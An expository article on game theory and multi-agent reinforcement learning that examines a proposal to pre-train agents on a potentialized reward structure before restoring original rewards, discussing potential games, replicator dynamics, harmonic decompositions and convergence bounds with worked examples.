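# Training on a potential game first, then on the original rewards, in multi-agent reinforcement learning

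## What is the proposal, and why start with a potential game?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at once, by trial and error, in a shared environment. Each agent adjusts its behaviour to raise its own reward, but that reward also depends on what the other agents do, and sometimes the agents keep cycling through the same behaviours and never settle. Fairly simple learners do settle in one family of games, called potential games. *A potentialization algorithm for games with applications to multi-agent learning* (Lakheshar and Rezagholi, 2026) describes a procedure, called potentialization, that replaces the rewards of any finite game with new ones that form a potential game.

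They end by suggesting two ways to use it. A designer could train the agents only on the new rewards, or could use "the potentialized reward structure during a burn-in phase" and later restore the original rewards. The burn-in version is more interesting because the agents finish by optimising the rewards the designer cares about. Lakheshar and Rezagholi justify it in one sentence, saying that the burn-in "speeds up the learning process on the 'common-interest-part' of the game" and then lets the agents "quickly focus on the 'competitive part'".

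That sentence is a conjecture, because their simulations ran each original game and its altered version separately and never switched from one to the other within a run. (Potential-based reward shaping, despite its name, is a different idea.) Judging whether the conjecture is plausible takes some game theory, starting with what a potential does for a group of learners.

### Games and moving targets

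A game in normal form has a finite list of agents, numbered $1$ to $n$, and gives each agent $i$ a finite set of actions $A_i$ and a reward function $u_i$. All agents choose at the same time, and agent $i$ receives the reward $u_i(a)$, where $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ is the joint action. The game has no changing state, and agents that learn in it play it repeatedly. The actions of everyone except agent $i$ are written $a_{-i}$, so $u_i(a_i, a_{-i})$ separates the agent's own action from the others' actions. An agent can also randomise, in which case $u_i$ stands for its expected reward.

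A joint action $a^*$ is a Nash equilibrium if no agent gains by changing its own action alone:

$$u_i(a_i^*, a_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(a_i, a_{-i}^*) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every action } a_i.$$

The equilibrium is strict if the inequality is strict for every $a_i \neq a_i^*$, so that an agent that deviates alone ends up worse off. The same definition covers randomised behaviour, but a strict equilibrium never involves randomising, since an agent mixes two actions in equilibrium only when both give it the same expected reward. Strictness matters for learning. Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026), in *What Preferences Can—and Cannot—Predict in Multi-Agent Online Learning*, note that for a large family of learning rules the strict equilibria are exactly the points that are stable and attract everything nearby. Agents pushed slightly away from a strict equilibrium therefore come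 back to it, which is not guaranteed for other equilibria.

The simplest way for agents to look for an equilibrium is for each to run an ordinary single-agent learning algorithm and treat the others as part of its environment. Such agents are called independent learners. A single controller could choose everyone's actions instead, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, and many applications need autonomous agents anyway. Single-agent algorithms assume a stationary environment, in which an action that earned a high reward last week still earns one today. Other learners break that assumption because their behavior changes as they learn. *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (Kianercy and Galstyan, 2011) describes each agent as learning in a time-varying environment produced by the others' learning, and *Dealing with Non-Stationarity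 in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2019) surveys methods for coping with this problem.

Matching pennies is a minimal example of the problem. Two agents each show heads or tails. The first wins a point if the coins match, and the second wins a point if they differ.

| | Second: heads | Second: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **First: heads** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
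| **First: tails** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

If both coins start on heads, the second agent gains a point by switching to tails. The coins now differ, so the first agent gains a point by switching to tails too. The second then switches back to heads, and the first follows, which returns both coins to heads. Each of these four changes benefits the agent making it, so the sequence is called an improvement cycle. The only equilibrium is for both agents to toss their coins fairly, and it is not strict.

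In the replicator equation, an idealised model of learning, the agents' probabilities orbit that equilibrium periodically and never get closer to it. More generally, *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann* (Boone and Piliouras, 2019) proves that in zero-sum games that have an equilibrium with every action in use, almost every path of the model returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. The average of the behaviour over time does converge to equilibrium, as *Preference graphs* (2025) notes, but this is little help to a designer who has to stop training at some point and deploy the agents as they behave at that moment.

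A better learning rule would not fix this in every game. Abbadi and colleagues cite several impossibility results about uncoupled rules, in which an agent's updates do not depend on the other agents' reward functions. No such rule reaches Nash equilibrium in every game, which is a reason to consider changing the game instead.

### Exact and ordinal potentials

A potential is one function $\Phi$ of the joint action that keeps track of every agent's incentives at once. It is an exact potential if, whenever one agent changes its action from $a_i$ to $a_i'$ while the others stay put,

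$$\Phi(a_i', a_{-i}) - \Phi(a_i, a_{-i}) = u_i(a_i', a_{-i}) - u_i(a_i, a_{-i}).$$

A game with such a function is an exact potential game. For example, in a common-interest game all agents receive the same reward, and that reward is the potential. Agents in a potential game can also have different rewards. Suppose drivers choose among roads, and each driver's cost is their own delay, which is $c_e(x_e)$ on road $e$ when $x_e$ drivers use it. Summing $c_e(1) + c_e(2) + \dots + c_e(x_e)$ over all roads gives an exact potential, with costs in place of rewards. When a driver switches from road $e$ to road $f$, the sum changes by $c_f(x_f + 1) - c_e(x_e)$, which is exactly the change in that driver's delay.

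Robert Rosenthal published on these congestion games in 1973. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley made a general theory out of the idea in their 1996 article *Potential Games*, to which Voorneveld (1996), in *Equilibria and Approximate Equilibria in Infinite Potential Games*, traces the concept. Their theory includes a looser kind of potential as well. An ordinal potential has to get only the sign of each gain right:

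$$\Phi(a_i', a_{-i}) > \Phi(a_i, a_{-i}) \iff u_i(a_i', a_{-i}) > u_i(a_i, a_{-i}).$$

Every exact potential is ordinal, but some ordinal potentials are not exact. *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo, 2011) gives a small game in which a single entry, $\theta$, determines what sort of potential the game has. The value of $\theta$ is very close to zero.

| | Column: A | Column: B |
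|---|---|---|
| **Row: A** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row: B** | 1, 0 | θ, 2 |

Each joint action lists the row agent's choice first. From (A,A), the row agent gains 1 by moving to (B,A). From there, the column agent gains 2 by moving to (B,B). From (A,B), the column agent gains 1 by moving to (A,A). Only the row agent's choice between (B,B) and (A,B) depends on $\theta$.

If $\theta$ is slightly positive, the row agent stays at (B,B), which is a strict equilibrium. The values 0, 1, 2 and 3 for (A,B), (A,A), (B,A) and (B,B) then form an ordinal potential, but no exact potential exists. An exact potential would return to its starting value after a cycle through all four joint actions, so the gains along the cycle would have to sum to zero. They sum to $1 + 2 - \theta + 1 = 4 - \theta$.

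If $\theta$ is slightly negative, the row agent prefers to move to (A,B), which closes the loop, and every move in it improves the reward of the agent making it. The game now has no potential of either kind, and agents that keep improving one at a time cycle forever. Candogan and colleagues built the example to show that a tiny change in one reward can determine whether agents settle or cycle.

Lakheshar and Rezagholi work with ordinal potentials, which preserve the direction of each incentive but not its size. They compute such a function $\Phi$ for an approximation of the original game and give it to every agent as the reward in the first phase. The justification is Monderer and Shapley's result that a game with the ordinal potential $\Phi$ has the same equilibria in non-random actions as the common-interest game in which everyone receives $\Phi$. If the original game already has an ordinal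 potential, the replacement therefore preserves those equilibria. Matching pennies has no potential, so the approximation cannot preserve the direction of all its incentives. In *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010) class it as a harmonic game, the opposite extreme from a potential game.

### Why improvement has to stop

Suppose the agents in a finite ordinal potential game take turns, and each changes its action only when the change raises its own reward. By definition, each such change also raises $\Phi$, so the agents can never return to an earlier joint action. The game has finitely many joint actions, so the changes must eventually stop. With two agents and ten actions each, there are 100 joint actions and therefore at most 99 changes. The agents stop only at a joint action where no agent can raise its reward by changing its action alone, which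 is a Nash equilibrium in which no agent randomises.

This works even if the agents know nothing about $\Phi$ or each other's rewards. The argument also proves that every finite ordinal potential game, unlike matching pennies, has an equilibrium in non-random actions.

Improvement cycles are clearly fatal to a potential, because $\Phi$ would have to rise at every step and still end where it began. Voorneveld and Norde (1997), in *A Characterization of Ordinal Potential Games*, found the exact condition. It concerns weak improvement cycles: closed sequences of single-agent changes in which no change hurts the agent that makes it and at least one change helps. A finite game has an ordinal potential if and only if it has no weak improvement cycle. (Infinite games have to meet a further condition on the ordering of the strategy space, which, according to *A Characterization of Ordinal Potential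 Games* (1996), an earlier version of the article, holds automatically whenever that space is countable.)

A weak cycle rules out an ordinal potential even if agents that move only for strict gains would not keep going round it. When $\theta = 0$ in the small game, the row agent is indifferent between (B,B) and (A,B), and the gains round the loop are 1, 2, 0 and 1. An ordinal potential would need equal values at (B,B) and (A,B), but it would also have to rise on the way from (A,B) through (A,A) and (B,A) to (B,B), which is impossible. Agents that move only for a strict gain still stop at (B,B), which remains an equilibrium but is no longer a strict one.

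A game without an ordinal potential does not always cycle. *Ordinal Potentials in Smooth Games* (Ewerhart, 2017) describes a still looser notion that covers this case, the generalised ordinal potential. It must rise whenever the moving agent gains, but may also rise when the agent does not. This is enough for the finite-improvement argument. Lakheshar and Rezagholi nonetheless enforce the stronger condition of Voorneveld and Norde, so their procedure flattens some loops in which improving agents would have stopped by themselves.

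The argument also assumes that agents take turns, which is a more serious mismatch with real learners. Independent learners all update at the same time, and this can prevent them from settling even in a common-interest game. Suppose two agents each get a point when their coins match, and nothing otherwise. If the coins start out different and both agents switch at once, the coins still differ, and the agents can go on like this indefinitely. The argument as it stands therefore does not cover independent learners.

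### From taking turns to learning together

The usual way round this is to let the agents change together, but only by tiny amounts. That is what the replicator equation describes. Let $\pi_{ik}$ be the probability that agent $i$ plays action $k$, let $\pi$ stand for everyone's probabilities together, and let $\pi_{-i}$ stand for those of everyone except agent $i$. Then

$$\dot{\pi}_{ik} = \pi_{ik}\,\big[\,u_i(k, \pi_{-i}) - u_i(\pi)\,\big],$$

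where the dot means the rate of change over time. The bracket is the advantage of action $k$: what it would pay against the others' current behaviour, minus what the agent now earns on average. Actions with a positive advantage become more likely and the rest fade. Biologists introduced the equation in the 1970s to describe how the shares of competing types in a population change.

Kianercy and Galstyan derive it from Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A Q-learner keeps an estimate $Q_k$ of what each action $k$ pays, and after a reward $r_k$ it moves the estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards that reward:

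$$Q_k \leftarrow Q_k + \alpha\,(r_k - Q_k).$$

It then picks action $k$ with a probability proportional to $e^{Q_k/T}$. The number $T$, the temperature, sets how much the agent explores: at a high temperature it chooses almost at random, and near zero it nearly always takes the action with the best estimate. Now shrink the time between updates towards zero, and replace the noisy individual rewards with the average reward of each action, given how the others currently behave. With time suitably rescaled, the choice probabilities follow

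$$\dot{\pi}_{ik} = \pi_{ik}\Big[\,u_i(k, \pi_{-i}) - u_i(\pi) - T \sum_j \pi_{ij} \ln \frac{\pi_{ik}}{\pi_{ij}}\Big].$$

The last term pulls the agent towards choosing at random. Let $T$ go to zero and it vanishes, which leaves the replicator equation.

Each of these steps idealises something. The derivation updates all of an agent's estimates at the same pace, whereas a real learner rarely updates its estimates for actions it rarely tries. (Kianercy and Galstyan mention a correction that weights each update by how seldom the agent plays the action, and it leads to the same limit.) The last step needs the most caution. Kianercy and Galstyan prove that two Q-learners with two actions each always converge if there is any positive amount of exploration. In matching pennies, they spiral in to playing each action half the time, and the endless orbits appear only at exactly zero exploration. Kianercy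 and Galstyan suspect that earlier researchers who reported cycles had mistaken slow convergence for no convergence. Lakheshar and Rezagholi simulate their agents with the zero-exploration equation, so their comparison may well make learning on the original games look worse than it would be with exploration. It is hard to guess by how much, since the proof relies on each agent having only two actions.

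What does a potential add? Let $\Phi(\pi)$ be the expected value of an exact potential when the agents behave according to $\pi$. If the probability $\pi_{ik}$ grows, $\Phi(\pi)$ responds at the rate $\Phi(k, \pi_{-i})$, so the total rate of change is the sum of $\Phi(k, \pi_{-i})\,\dot{\pi}_{ik}$ over all agents and actions. Each agent's probabilities always add up to one, which means that its $\dot{\pi}_{ik}$ add up to zero, and subtracting the constant $\Phi(\pi)$ from every $\Phi(k, \pi_{-i})$ therefore changes nothing. But $\Phi(k, \pi_{-i}) - \Phi(\pi)$ is just the agent's own advantage, because the potential is exact. The advantage thus enters twice, and

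$$\frac{d}{dt}\Phi(\pi) = \sum_i \sum_k \pi_{ik}\,\big[\,u_i(k, \pi_{-i}) - u_i(\pi)\,\big]^2 \;\ge\; 0.$$

The potential $\Phi$ rises until every action an agent still uses gives it the same reward. The agents cannot cycle, because returning to an earlier point would require lowering $\Phi$. Mathematicians call a function that only moves in one direction like this a Lyapunov function, and *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games* (2014) says that essentially all convergence proofs for learning in games are built around finding one.

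Lakheshar and Rezagholi state that an ordinal potential is also a Lyapunov function for the replicator equation, but this is too strong, at least for the potential's expected value. In the earlier small game with $\theta$ slightly above zero, assigning 0, 100, 101 and 102 to (A,B), (A,A), (B,A) and (B,B) gives a valid ordinal potential, since only the order matters. If the row agent plays B nine times in ten and the column agent plays A and B with equal probability, the column agent earns 1.7 more from B than from A, so it shifts towards B. The expected potential then falls, because this shift puts more weight on (A,B), where the potential is 0, and the loss is larger than the gain from the row agent's own shift.

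The slip doesn't affect their method, because their first-phase rewards form a common-interest game. The shared reward in such a game is an exact potential, so the squared formula applies. Abbadi and colleagues prove that ordinal potential games are also well behaved when no agent is ever indifferent between two of its actions. In that case, the smallest regions that attract all nearby replicator paths are exactly the game's strict equilibria.

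The argument is weaker on step size, because the formula holds for infinitely small steps and real learners take finite ones. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) proves that in congestion games with very large populations, standard learning rules can become chaotic when their steps are too big, even though these games have a potential. Small enough steps restore convergence but make the agents slow to respond, which is a drawback for a proposal whose appeal is speed.

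### Settling on a bad outcome

A potential can lead agents to an equilibrium that is bad for all of them, because a change in $\Phi$ reflects only the moving agent's gain and not the effect on the others. In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Kianercy and Galstyan use, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 2 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other agent gets 0. Defecting gains an agent 1 against a cooperator and 2 against a defector, so this is an exact potential game, with a potential of 0 at mutual cooperation, 1 when one agent defects and 3 when both do. Under the replicator equation, the agents reach the maximum of the potential, where both defect and each gets 2 instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating.

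Computer scientists measure losses of this kind with the price of anarchy, which is the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost the agents could achieve together. In congestion games whose delays grow linearly with traffic, this ratio is at most 5/2. Piliouras and colleagues argue that it poorly predicts how learning agents will perform, because the non-random equilibria that prove the bound tight are unstable, and learners that start at random almost never reach them.

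That is some reassurance about the worst case, but stable equilibria can be bad too. In the stag hunt, another of Kianercy and Galstyan's examples, two agents get 6 each if they hunt the stag together and 2 each if they both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, it gets nothing and the other gets 3. Both "stag, stag" and "hare, hare" are strict equilibria, and which one the agents reach depends on where they start. They end up hunting the stag together if both start with a probability of hunting it above 2/5, and hunting hares for a third of the reward if both start below 2/5. This is the problem of equilibrium selection. A burn-in phase cannot avoid it, because the agents' behaviour at the end of the first phase is their starting point under the original rewards.

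## How can the common-interest part of a game be separated from the competitive part?

The argument for a burn-in phase depends on a game having a common-interest part, which agents can learn first, and a competitive part, which they can learn afterwards. Game theory has two standard ways to split a game into these parts. They give the same result in some games, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma the common-interest part rewards cooperating under one split and defecting under the other. The meaning of Lakheshar and Rezagholi's conjecture therefore depends on which split is used.

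### Splitting a game by its gains

Candogan and colleagues begin with a graph. Each joint action is a point, and a link joins two points if exactly one agent acts differently in them. Moving along a link from $a$ to $b$ changes the reward of the agent that moves by

$$X(a,b) = u_i(b) - u_i(a),$$

and moving back changes it by the same amount with the opposite sign. A set of numbers like this is a flow on the graph. Whether a joint action is an equilibrium depends only on these gains, so the flow is enough to find every equilibrium, although it doesn't reveal how much the agents earn there.

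In an exact potential game, the gain on every link is the difference $\Phi(b) - \Phi(a)$. No function achieves this in other games, but one comes closest, in the sense that it minimises the total squared error

$$\sum_{\text{links}} \big[\Phi(b) - \Phi(a) - X(a,b)\big]^2 .$$

This is an ordinary least-squares problem. Its solution satisfies one linear equation for each joint action $a$:

$$\sum_i \sum_{b_i} \big[\Phi(b_i, a_{-i}) - \Phi(a)\big] = \sum_i \sum_{b_i} \big[u_i(b_i, a_{-i}) - u_i(a)\big].$$

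The right-hand side adds up what the agents would gain from every single-agent move away from $a$, and the left-hand side adds up the changes in $\Phi$ for the same moves. Together, the equations determine $\Phi$ up to a constant.

A game is harmonic if the right-hand side is zero at every joint action, so that the gains from moving away from it cancel the losses. The best-fitting $\Phi$ is then constant. Matching pennies is harmonic because, whatever the coins show, one agent would gain by turning over its coin and the other would lose the same amount by turning over its own.

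It remains to turn the flows back into rewards. Let $\Pi_i f$ stand for a function $f$ minus its average over agent $i$'s own actions, with everyone else's actions fixed. Each agent's reward then has three components:

$$u_i = \underbrace{\Pi_i \Phi}_{\text{potential}} \;+\; \underbrace{\Pi_i u_i - \Pi_i \Phi}_{\text{harmonic}} \;+\; \underbrace{u_i - \Pi_i u_i}_{\text{nonstrategic}} .$$

Candogan and colleagues prove that every finite game splits uniquely into potential, harmonic and nonstrategic components. The nonstrategic component is each agent's average reward over its own actions, so only the other agents can change it. Removing the harmonic component leaves the closest exact potential game, if distance is the sum of squared differences in rewards, weighted by each agent's number of actions.

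### A worked game

Suppose a row agent and a column agent each choose A or B. They play matching pennies with stakes of 1, in which the row agent wants to match, and each gets a bonus of 0.5 if both choose A. The graph of this game is a single loop with four links. From AA to AB, BB, BA and back to AA, the agent that moves at each step gains 1.5, 2, 2 and 2.5 respectively. All four gains are positive, so the loop is an improvement cycle.

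The gains sum to 8, whereas an exact potential would make them sum to zero. The least-squares fit spreads this discrepancy evenly, which puts a harmonic gain of 2 on each link. What remains is −0.5, 0, 0 and 0.5, and these are the changes in a function $\Phi$ that equals 0.5 at AA and 0 everywhere else. In terms of rewards (row agent first), the split looks like this:

| Joint action | Original game | Potential | Harmonic | Nonstrategic |
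|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 1.5, −0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 | 1, −1 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| AB | −1, 1 | 0, −0.25 | −1, 1 | 0, 0.25 |
| BA | −1, 1 | −0.25, 0 | −1, 1 | 0.25, 0 |
| BB | 1, −1 | 0, 0 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

The harmonic component is matching pennies. The potential and nonstrategic components add up to the bonus, which is 0.5 for each agent at AA and zero elsewhere.

### What each component does to equilibria

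A potential component on its own always has a pure equilibrium, meaning one in which no agent randomises. Here, AA is a strict one. Harmonic games almost never have a pure equilibrium, because it would require every agent to be indifferent between all its actions. At such an equilibrium no agent gains by switching actions, so every term in the harmonic condition is zero or negative, and the terms can sum to zero only if they are all zero. Harmonic games do always have an equilibrium in which every agent chooses uniformly at random. Candogan and colleagues show that this is generically the only equilibrium when there are two agents with equally many actions.

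The nonstrategic component does not affect a game's equilibria, but it can affect how good they are for the agents. Candogan and colleagues prove that changing this component alone can turn any game into one whose non-random equilibria are exactly its Pareto optimal joint actions, meaning those from which no change would help one agent without hurting another. A learner that responds only to what it gains by changing its own action cannot detect such a change to the game.

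The equilibrium of the whole game need not resemble the equilibria of its components. In the worked game, at equilibrium, the row agent plays A with probability 4/7 and the column agent plays A with probability 4/9. These strategies differ from both AA and the even mixture of matching pennies.

How much of a game the potential component can capture depends heavily on the number of agents. Candogan and colleagues count the dimensions of each component, meaning how many numbers are needed to specify it. With two agents and two actions each, the gains have four dimensions, three of which belong to the potential component. With ten agents and two actions each, the gains have 5,120 dimensions, and only 1,023 belong to the potential component. If that game's rewards were independent random numbers with equal variance, the potential component would account for about a fifth of the expected squared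 size of the two strategic components. Real tasks have more structure, but in a large game with loosely related rewards, a first phase that kept only the potential component could still discard most of the agents' incentives.

The components can also be less local than the original game. Arditti, Como and Fagnani (2020), in *Graphical Games and Decomposition*, study games on networks, in which an agent's reward depends only on its own action and those of its neighbours. In the potential and harmonic components, two agents that both influence a third may also influence each other directly, even if they had no link in the original game. A designer who uses these components as rewards may therefore have to make an agent's reward depend on agents that did not directly affect it before. This doesn't happen when each original reward is a sum of rewards from separate two-agent games.

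A more basic weakness is that the split depends on the units of reward. If two agents each get 1 for choosing the same action and 0 otherwise, doubling the second agent's rewards doesn't change their equilibria, and they still agree about every joint action. But the gains round the loop no longer cancel, so the game has a harmonic component. In their work on near-potential games, Candogan and colleagues partly address this by searching for the scaling of each agent's rewards that brings the game closest to a potential game. Ordinal potentials avoid the problem entirely because they don't depend on the size of gains.

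### Two meanings of common interest

The simpler split applies to games with two agents. It gives both of them the average of their rewards and puts what is left into a zero-sum game:

$$(u_1, u_2) = \Big(\tfrac{u_1+u_2}{2}, \tfrac{u_1+u_2}{2}\Big) + \Big(\tfrac{u_1-u_2}{2}, \tfrac{u_2-u_1}{2}\Big).$$

Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai used this split to define the "coco" (cooperative-competitive) value, a proposal for what two agents should receive if they can make binding agreements and pay each other. Each agent starts with the highest half-sum available in the game. The value of the zero-sum half-difference game is then added to the first agent's share and subtracted from the second agent's. That value is the most the first agent can guarantee itself on average in the zero-sum game.

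In the worked game, the half-sum is 0.5 at AA and 0 elsewhere, and the half-difference is matching pennies, whose value is zero. The coco value is therefore 0.5 for each agent. To reach it, the agents would agree to play AA, where they earn 1.5 and −0.5, and the row agent would give the column agent 1. Without an agreement, they earn 1/9 and 1/7 on average at the equilibrium. Independent learners can't sign contracts or make side payments, so the coco value describes a fair bargain and does not predict what they will learn.

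Both splits isolate matching pennies in the worked game, because the bonus is the same for both agents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they come apart. Here is the earlier version again, except that two defectors now get 1 each instead of 2:

| Joint action | Rewards | Exact potential | Half-sum | Half-difference (first agent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Only the second defects | 0, 4 | 1 | 2 | −2 |
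| Only the first defects | 4, 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

An agent gains 1 by defecting whatever the other agent does, so the game has an exact potential and its harmonic component is zero. By the measure of Candogan and colleagues, it therefore contains no conflict. However, the potential is highest at mutual defection, while the half-sum is highest at mutual cooperation.

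The disagreement comes from the nonstrategic component. An agent gets 3.5 on average over its own two actions when its partner cooperates, and 0.5 when its partner defects. The difference of 3 is the whole benefit of having a cooperative partner, and the potential excludes it because no agent can obtain it by changing its own action. The half-sum includes half of the partner's reward. When an agent cooperates, it lowers its own reward by 1 and raises its partner's by 3, so the half-sum rises by 1.

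In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents therefore learn to defect if the first phase rewards them with the potential, and to cooperate if it rewards them with the half-sum. Both give all agents the same reward, and a designer could reasonably describe either as training on the common interest. Lakheshar and Rezagholi use a potential, so their first phase would favour defection in this game.

Candogan and colleagues prefer their own split to the half-sum because their split doesn't change when someone adds to an agent's reward an amount that depends only on the others' actions. Such an addition changes the half-sum, even though it leaves every agent's incentives the same. This is a good argument for using their split to predict what self-interested learners will do, but a designer who cares about the agents' total reward may want the information that the potential omits.

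The half-difference isn't a reliable measure of conflict either. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it is a zero-sum game in which defecting always raises an agent's reward by 2. This makes it a potential game too, so learners settle in it easily. More generally, zero-sum games and harmonic games overlap but are not the same. Legacci, Mertikopoulos and Pradelski (2024), in *A Geometric Decomposition of Finite Games*, point out that a zero-sum game can have a strict equilibrium, to which learners then converge, but a harmonic game never has one. They also give an example of a harmonic game that is not zero-sum, in which one agent has two actions and the other has three.

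### How learners behave in each component

In potential games, the replicator equation converges, and so does the step-by-step learning rule behind it, called exponential or multiplicative weights. Legacci and colleagues note that this holds even if agents observe only the rewards they receive.

Harmonic games are the opposite of potential games. Legacci and colleagues prove that in a harmonic game with any number of agents, almost every path of the replicator equation keeps returning close to its start. Boone and Piliouras had already proved this kind of recurrence for zero-sum games.

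Part of the proof is short enough to give here. Consider the quantity

$$E(\pi) = -\sum_i \sum_k \ln \pi_{ik},$$

which is smallest when all agents choose uniformly at random and grows without limit as any probability approaches zero. Under the replicator equation, $\ln \pi_{ik}$ changes at a rate equal to the advantage of action $k$, so

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = -\sum_i \sum_k \big[u_i(k, \pi_{-i}) - u_i(\pi)\big].$$

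The double sum is the average of the harmonic condition over the joint actions that the agents might play. In a harmonic game it is always zero, and $E$ stays constant. The agents therefore can't abandon any action, and they can't approach the uniform equilibrium unless they start there.

A constant $E$ does not by itself guarantee that the agents return. To establish this, Legacci and colleagues measure volume using a geometry in which the replicator equation moves each agent in the direction that raises its own reward fastest. They show that the equation preserves the volume of every set of starting points if and only if the game is harmonic. The space of all behaviours has a finite volume in this geometry, so a classical theorem of Poincaré implies recurrence, because a set that keeps its volume while moving through a finite space must eventually overlap with where it was before. This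 equivalence is a strong reason to define conflict as the harmonic component when the learners follow the replicator equation. Candogan and colleagues arrived at the same class of games by fitting potentials to graphs, without considering volumes.

Both halves of the contrast describe an idealised model. Kianercy and Galstyan's Q-learners spiral in to the equilibrium of matching pennies if they explore at all. Finite steps have a different effect, which *Chaos of Learning Beyond Zero-sum and Coordination via Game Decompositions* (Cheung and Tao, 2020) studies for multiplicative weights. In this algorithm, each agent keeps a running total of what each action would have earned, multiplied by a step size, and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of these totals. Cheung and Tao call learning chaotic if a tiny difference between the starting totals can grow exponentially.

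Their test for chaos uses the simpler split. Let $A_{jk}$ and $B_{jk}$ be the two agents' rewards when the first plays $j$ and the second plays $k$. Let $x_j$ and $y_k$ be the probabilities of those actions, $A_j$ the first agent's expected reward from $j$, and $B_k$ the second agent's expected reward from $k$. A small cloud of starting totals expands if

$$C = -\sum_{j,k} x_j\, y_k\, (A_{jk} - A_j)(B_{jk} - B_k)$$

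is positive, and an expanding cloud must also become wider. Cheung and Tao prove that $C$ for a whole game is the sum of its values for the half-difference and the half-sum. The half-difference never contributes a negative amount, and the half-sum never contributes a positive one.

Which contribution is larger depends on how strongly the value of one agent's action depends on the other agent's action. With two actions each, the strength of this dependence is |AA + BB − AB − BA|, where each term is a matrix entry. It is 4 for the half-difference of the worked game and 0.5 for the half-sum. Because the half-difference has the larger value, Cheung and Tao's theorem implies chaos for any sufficiently small step size, as long as every action keeps some minimum probability. Games in which the half-difference has the larger value aren't rare exceptions, since a typical one keeps this property when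 its rewards change slightly.

The chaos may be too slow to matter, though. With a step size of 0.01 and a minimum action probability of 10%, the theorem guarantees a growth rate of at least about 1.5 millionths per update in the worked game. At that rate, an error could take some 650,000 updates to grow by a factor of 2.7, though actual growth may be faster. In zero-sum games, multiplicative weights also drifts towards strategies that give some actions almost no probability, so the agents may leave the region where the guarantee applies.

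A small change to the algorithm reverses these results. In the optimistic version of multiplicative weights, agents count the latest rewards twice and subtract the previous ones. Clouds of starting totals then expand in common-interest and potential games, while Cheung and Tao cite a proof that the algorithm converges to equilibrium in zero-sum games. Whether the potential component is easier to learn therefore depends partly on the learning rule, which matters for a proposal to train on that component first.

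### Games that are close to a potential game

If the harmonic component is small, one might hope that learners behave almost as they would without it. Candogan and colleagues make this precise with a distance called the maximum pairwise difference. It is the largest amount by which any single-agent gain differs between two games $G$ and $\hat G$:

$$d(G, \hat G) = \max_{i,\,a,\,b_i} \Big| \big[u_i(b_i, a_{-i}) - u_i(a)\big] - \big[\hat u_i(b_i, a_{-i}) - \hat u_i(a)\big] \Big| .$$

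Finding the potential game that minimises this distance is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can solve if the game is small enough to write down. If the minimum distance is $\delta$, no agent can gain more than $\delta$ under the original rewards by deviating from an equilibrium of the potential game.

The guarantee for learners is weaker. If agents take turns in random order and change their actions only for a gain, Candogan and colleagues prove that they eventually stay among joint actions where no agent could gain more than $\delta N$ by changing its own action, where $N$ is the number of joint actions. The proof considers a cycle of action changes that returns to the same joint action. In the potential game, the gains over the cycle sum to zero. In the original game, each gain is at most $\delta$ larger, and the cycle has at most $N$ steps, so the gains sum to at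 most $\delta N$. No gain is negative, so none can exceed this total.

The bound is useless for the worked game because no agent can ever gain more than 2.5, and the bound is 8. The gains around the game's loop sum to 8, which puts the nearest potential game at distance 2 and gives that bound. The bound also loosens quickly as the number of agents grows. Ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions, so a bound of 0.1 requires a distance below 0.0001.

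Candogan and colleagues obtain a different kind of bound for fictitious play, in which each agent responds to how often the others have used each action so far. With $n$ agents, the potential at these frequencies ends up at least as high as its lowest value among behaviours from which no agent could gain more than $n\delta$ by changing only its own behaviour. The number of joint actions does not appear in the bound, which makes it more promising for large games.

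Learning can still be sensitive to small changes in the rewards. In another of their examples, two agents choose among A, B and C. Both get 1 if they choose the same action. Otherwise A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and the winner gets 1 and the loser 0. If ties between best replies go to the action that comes first in the alphabet, fictitious play settles on an equilibrium from any non-random start. If the reward for matching is slightly less than 1, the best reply to A is C, the best reply to C is B, and the best reply to B is A. The agents then cycle through the actions in that order, staying longer with each successive one, and the action frequencies never settle.

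The example is compatible with the bounds because neither version is near a potential game. In both versions, the gains around one loop of four links sum to 3, so each version is at a distance of at least 0.75 from any potential game, even though no reward exceeds 1. The small game with $\theta$ discussed earlier is also far from any potential game, at a distance of about 1. That game has an ordinal potential when $\theta$ is slightly positive, so an ordinal potential does not guarantee that learning will be robust to a small change in rewards.

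### Why the components do not predict the whole

Candogan and colleagues give another game with two actions each, in which the agents earn 8 and 2 at AA, 8 and 8 at AB, 2 and 2 at BA, and 12 and 10 at BB. The gains around the same loop as before are 6, 4, −8 and 6, which again sum to 8. The harmonic component is therefore the same matching pennies game as in the worked game, and the distance to the nearest potential game is again 2. However, agents that improve one at a time now stop at BB. By leaving BB, the column agent would gain 2 in the harmonic component but lose 10 in the potential component. In the worked game, no potential loss is large enough to cancel a harmonic gain, so the agents cycle forever.

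The replicator equation gives the same verdict on the worked game. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities with which the row and column agents play A. The equation becomes

$$\dot p = p(1-p)(4.5q - 2), \qquad \dot q = q(1-q)(2 - 3.5p),$$

and differentiating shows that it keeps the product $p^{2}(1-p)^{1.5}q^{2}(1-q)^{2.5}$ constant. The agents therefore travel on closed orbits around the equilibrium at $p = 4/7$ and $q = 4/9$. Adding the potential component to matching pennies has moved the centre of the orbits, but it has brought the agents no closer to settling.

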